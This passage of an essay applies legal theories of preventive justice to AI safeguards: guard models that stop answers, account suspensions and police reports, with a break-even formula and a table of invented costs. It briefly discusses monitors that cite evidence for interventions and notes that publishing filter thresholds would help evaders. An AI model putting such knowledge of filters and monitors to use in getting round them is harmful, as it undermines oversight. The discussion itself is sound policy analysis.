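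The most persuasive reply comes from Kimberly Ferzan, who thinks people can forfeit their right to object through their actions. In *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* (2014), she compares a gunman who says "I am going to kill you" with a man someone has pushed down a well towards a person at the bottom. Both are deadly, but only the gunman has forfeited his right to object if a defender stops him. He can't protest that he might have missed or changed his mind.

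Ferzan (2011) argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* that someone who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him. An official body would first have to find that he had a culpable intention, had acted on it and planned to finish. It could then have him supervised, but only to prevent that crime and only until he gave up the intention. In *Danger*, Alexander and Ferzan would rather the state restrict dangerous people openly than stretch inchoate offences to cover them, as it does now.

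How sure the state must be before it intervenes depends partly on how bad its mistakes would be. Ferzan argues that wrongly preventing someone from acting is not as bad as wrongly punishing him. Moving a cookie jar out of a child's reach does the child no great injustice, even if the child was not going to take a cookie. A false conviction also usually leaves the real criminal free, but when a prediction is false, there may be no criminal to catch. And missing a real threat allows a harm that someone could have stopped. These reasons favor requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ferzan would still tentatively advise a legislature to require the higher standard, because states have far more resources than the people they restrain and tend to overreact to threats.

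### Stopping software and restraining people

Carvalho criticises Ashworth and Zedner for applying the principles of punishment to prevention without examining closely enough what justifies prevention. Their objections are therefore harder to apply to software, because an operator who stops a program is not punishing anyone. Some of their reasons are weaker here, but others still justify protecting the user.

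An agent that is about to delete a database is much more like Nozick's roulette wheel than his arming neighbour. Unless the agent has interests of its own, blocking it restricts only the user's freedom. The user might lose a single answer or, at the other extreme, be arrested.

One objection to intervening early is that it removes the chance to change one's mind. A model might have refused in its next sentence, but a guard that cuts it off before then doesn't wrong it, though the developer loses some evidence about whether the model would have stopped by itself. A refusal doesn't take that chance from the user either. If a chatbot won't tell a man about poisons, he can still decide not to poison anyone, and he has more time to think. The objection is much stronger against detaining him.

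Yaffe's point about imminence also has little force here, because nobody claims that an interrupted program deserved to be interrupted. It still matters how far off the harm is, but mainly because a distant harm leaves time to find out more before intervening.

Users, unlike the program itself, need fair warning about the kinds of conduct that can lose them an answer, an account or their privacy. A company can publish its rules but withhold the exact score that triggers its filter, since publishing the score would mostly help people who want to evade the filter.

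The presumption of innocence still protects users, especially where a company builds a serious response on several minor ones. OpenAI, for example, may pause an account after ending several chats that seem fixated on violence. Like a preventive order, each ended chat can rest on fairly weak evidence and then become a basis for the later penalty. A crime novelist might lose three chats over the same scene and then lose the account. The three flags would look like a pattern, although they were the same mistake made three times. Before pausing the account, someone should reread the conversations instead of counting the flags.

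The limits of prediction apply to software in full, as the arithmetic of rare cases shows.

### Matching the response to the evidence

So far the rule has assumed a choice between stopping and doing nothing. In practice, responses range from a clarifying question to a report to the police, and they differ greatly in what they cost an innocent person. An operator who is considering a stronger response B in place of a milder one A should count only the difference between them:

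p × H × (s_B − s_A) > (1 − p) × (C_B − C_A)

The table shows this calculation for four responses, using invented costs and shares. Each percentage in the last two columns is the probability of harm at which that row's response becomes worth choosing over the one in the row above.

| Response | Share of harm prevented | Cost if the user is harmless | Probability needed, harm of 1,000 | Probability needed, harm of 100,000 |
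|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | 20% | 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Stop the answer or action | 60% | 10 | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| Suspend the account while a person reads the chats | 70% | 40 | 23% | 0.3% |
| Report the user to the police | 90% | 400 | 64% | 1.8% |

An alarm from the rare-case detector raises the probability to about 0.1 percent. This justifies only a question if the harm is 1,000. If the harm is 100,000, it also justifies stopping the answer, but not yet suspending the account.

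If a banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, a ban may prevent no more harm than ending the chat. In that case, s_B − s_A in the formula is zero, and no probability of harm would justify the ban as prevention.

The bottom right figure is more troubling. If reports become worthwhile at 1.8 percent, a company could send the police to about 56 harmless people for each dangerous one. The harm prevented would offset the harm done, but each of the 56 could fairly ask what they had done to deserve a police visit. The rule adds up harm across everyone and ignores who bears it, so the same nurses, novelists and angry teenagers might be reported again and again for other people's safety.

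Ferzan's condition is a good limit on this arithmetic. A response that may deprive someone of their liberty should require evidence that the person intends harm and has done something to further that intention. A high score or a resemblance to past attackers is not enough. A declared plan may show the intention, but the company will often need the police to find out whether the person has acted on it. The condition should therefore govern what the police may do to someone, but a company can report a person to them on less evidence.

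This suggests a different standard of evidence for each response:

- **A clarifying question** needs no suspicion of anyone. Like moving the cookie jar, it accuses nobody, provided that it is politely worded.
- **Stopping an answer or action** needs enough evidence in the text, the action or its context to pass the break-even probability. A guard model can decide this alone, but it should record its reasons. Gu and colleagues have their monitor cite the earliest record that supports each intervention, so that someone can check it afterwards.
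- **Suspending an account** needs a person who has read the conversations and thinks that the danger, or the breach of the rules, is real. The user should hear the reason and have a way to appeal.
- **A report to the police** needs a credible risk to somebody, with specific facts that officers can check. The police then need their own grounds for an arrest, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction.

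A company can apply these standards only if it has time. When a user announces an immediate attack, as the man in Sydney allegedly did, the company has to call the police based on the evidence it already has.
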